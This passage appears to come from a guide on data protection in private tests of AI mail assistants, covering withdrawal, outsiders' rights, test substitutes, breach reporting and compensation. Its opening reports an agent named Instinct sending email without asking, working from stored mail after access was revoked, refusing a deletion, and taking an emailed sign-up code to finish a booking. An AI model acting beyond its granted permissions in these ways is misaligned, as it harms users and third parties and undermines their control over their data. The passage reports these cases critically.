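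Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, said Instinct had sent an "innocuous" email from her account without asking. She disconnected her email. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674* (2026), the company behind Instinct later said it took such complaints seriously and had changed the product to block certain actions.

Claire Vo, who founded a software company, reported that Instinct summarised her inbox three hours after she had disconnected her Google account. Instinct had kept copies of her emails and was searching those. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1675* (2026), the last stored email dated from before the disconnection, and nobody has confirmed that Instinct could still reach her Gmail. OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026), an AI-generated entry, goes beyond this evidence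 when it describes continued access to inboxes after users had revoked it.

Instinct's terms support that explanation. Norton's *Is Instinct safe to use?* quotes the terms in force on 2 September as stating that "even if you disconnect a Connected Service, we may still use" the indexed data unless the user requests deletion. Norton sells a competing assistant, so it has a reason to emphasise Instinct's faults, but the quotation closely matches Vo's account, and the behaviour that alarmed her was probably by design.

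Asking for deletion did not always work either. Captain Compliance's *Instinct's AI Assistant Can Book the Table — and Keep the Inbox* reports that another tester, Peter Yang, said Instinct would not delete his Gmail records and that the team later added a setting for this. A third, Anita Kirkovska, was worried when Instinct took a sign-up code from her email to complete a restaurant booking. She had wanted the table, but the same ability could let an agent into any account that uses emailed codes.

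Testers also shared screenshots of terms that gave the company a "perpetual and irrevocable" licence to use their material, including for training. Norton adds that training was on by default, but users could opt out or put information in a protected "Vault".

According to the OECD's entry, the private test took place in San Francisco, so the GDPR may not have applied to these testers. If Instinct were offered to people in the EU, a licence could not override their right to withdraw consent or, where it applies, their right to erasure. A setting that is on by default would not count as consent, though the company might try to rely on legitimate interests instead.

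Despite these problems, Bhatia (2026) called Instinct incredibly useful in *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, published in October, while remaining worried about privacy. Many testers will probably keep using the product despite similar worries, so the developer should not take continued use as proof that they are happy with how it handles their data.

### Leaving the test

Vo's experience suggests that a developer should treat withdrawal as several operations, and their order matters.

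1. **Stop the work.** Cancel scheduled tasks and any emails waiting to go out. Otherwise an agent can keep producing summaries from stored copies.
2. **Revoke the access tokens.** This includes tokens held by other agents that share the connection.
3. **Delete the copies.** These may be in the search index, the agent's memory, the logs, and the samples that graders use. Outside companies that supply the model or other services may have copies too.
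4. **Tell the volunteer what remains.** Backups, for example, may take another 30 days to expire.

The AEPD says developers must design memory and logs so that people can exercise their rights over the data in them. It also warns that logs may contain information about people whose data the agent should never have processed. The developer could check its procedure by planting an unusual phrase in a test mailbox, letting the assistant read it, withdrawing the mailbox, and then searching every system for the phrase. It should also ask the assistant about the phrase.

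Training is much harder to reverse, because a developer cannot simply find one person's letters in a trained model and remove them. The ICO warns that outsiders may be able to extract personal information from models that contain it. The developer should therefore wait to train on any test data until volunteers have had time to leave, perhaps a month after the preview.

Deleting everything immediately can hurt the volunteer too. If the assistant has deleted the accountant's letters, its log may be the only proof of what happened. The GDPR allows a company to keep data it needs for legal claims. The developer could also offer the volunteer a copy of the log before erasing the rest.

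Withdrawals can also distort the results. Suppose the preview has 28 wrongful deletions, each in a different mailbox, and 20 of the affected volunteers withdraw in annoyance. If the developer erases their results, it will count 8 failures in the remaining 274,400 tasks, or about 1 in 34,000, when the real rate was 1 in 10,000. The developer should keep an anonymous count of tasks and failures, which does not require keeping anyone's messages.

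### The people who cannot opt out

People who appear in a user's data, such as the user's accountant, cannot withdraw by disconnecting an account. Grantham-Philips (2026) observed in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* that an agent works better the more it knows about its user, and perhaps also about the user's friends, family and colleagues. The ICO calls the use of people's data without their knowledge "invisible processing" and points out that it can prevent them from exercising their rights.

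A volunteer can reasonably decide alone to let the mail assistant find and file letters from their accountant. People have long asked human assistants to sort their post, and the AEPD notes that replacing an administrator with an agent may involve the same data processing. But the volunteer cannot consent, on the accountant's behalf, to the developer's staff reading those letters or using them to train a model.

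The same limit applies at work, where a doctor or shop owner who joins a preview has not obtained consent from patients or customers. The clinic or shop needs its own legal basis for using their data, must tell them about any new recipients, and may also have duties of confidentiality. If an agent makes significant decisions without human involvement, as the recruitment agent might, people also have a right to contest those decisions and ask for human review.

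The GDPR normally requires a controller that gets people's data from someone else to inform them within a month, unless this would take disproportionate effort. The mail assistant's test could reach 50,000 outsiders, and to contact them all, the developer would first have to compile their addresses from private mail. A public notice would be less intrusive, and the assistant could link to it in every email it sends. The developer should also let outsiders object. If the accountant objected, the software could skip that address in all 1,000 mailboxes.

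Few outsiders will ever see the notice, so it is better to reduce the number of them in the test.

| Substitute | What it can replace | Its main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic mailboxes | Real mail in tests of deletion caps, approval screens and known attacks | They cannot show how often the assistant fails on real mail |
| Masked copies | Names and addresses in many replays | Details in the text may still identify people |
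| New accounts for staff | Outsiders in the first tests of real sending and deleting | Employees know the product and may write unusually tidy mail |
| New accounts for volunteers | Old private mail in tests with real newsletters | They lack years of disorganised correspondence |

If the developer masks the accountant's name as "Person 17" but someone can still link the two, the letters remain personal data, according to EDPB guidelines reposted by Europrivacy. The developer would still need a legal basis, a deletion date and proper security.

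Testing on staff accounts protects outsiders only if the accounts are new, because an employee's ordinary mailbox contains messages from customers and job applicants. Employees may also find it hard to refuse when their employer asks for volunteers. The ICO warns that staff who experiment with agents can quickly start using personal information in ways nobody anticipated, which makes it harder for a company's data protection officer to keep track.

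### Incidents and compensation

Under the GDPR, a personal data breach includes accidental loss and destruction as well as leaks. If the mail assistant permanently deletes two years of letters, the developer may have a breach to assess even though no stranger has seen them. The developer must report a breach to the authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the developer must also tell the people affected. If a medical letter goes to the wrong address, the people affected include the person whose diagnosis is in it, who may not be the volunteer.

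Before joining, volunteers should know how to report a mistake, how quickly the developer will respond, and whether it will help them recover lost data. They should also know that the developer may contact anyone who writes to them and is affected by a serious breach, which could be awkward for a volunteer who hasn't told their family about the test.

Testers also need to know who pays for the agent's mistakes. According to Norton, Instinct's terms treat any purchase the agent makes as the user's own and leave disputes to the user and the seller. A tester could easily assume that the company would pay for mistakes made by an unfinished product, so a developer with terms like these should state them on the sign-up page.

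Terms of this kind cannot remove the right to compensation under the GDPR. Anyone who suffers damage, including distress, because a controller or processor broke the rules can claim, whether or not they are a customer. The volunteer's sister could therefore have a claim if poor security exposed her diagnosis, but she would have to prove that the developer broke the GDPR and that this harmed her. The Product Liability Directive would probably not compensate her unless the leak caused a medically recognised injury.

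The accountant's position is weaker because an unwanted request to stop sending mail, though annoying, does not necessarily involve a breach of data protection law. It may still create a few hours of work. A developer that wants to treat outsiders fairly could set aside money for small losses like this and pay without requiring proof of a legal violation. Paying €200 for each of 28 failures would cost €5,600.
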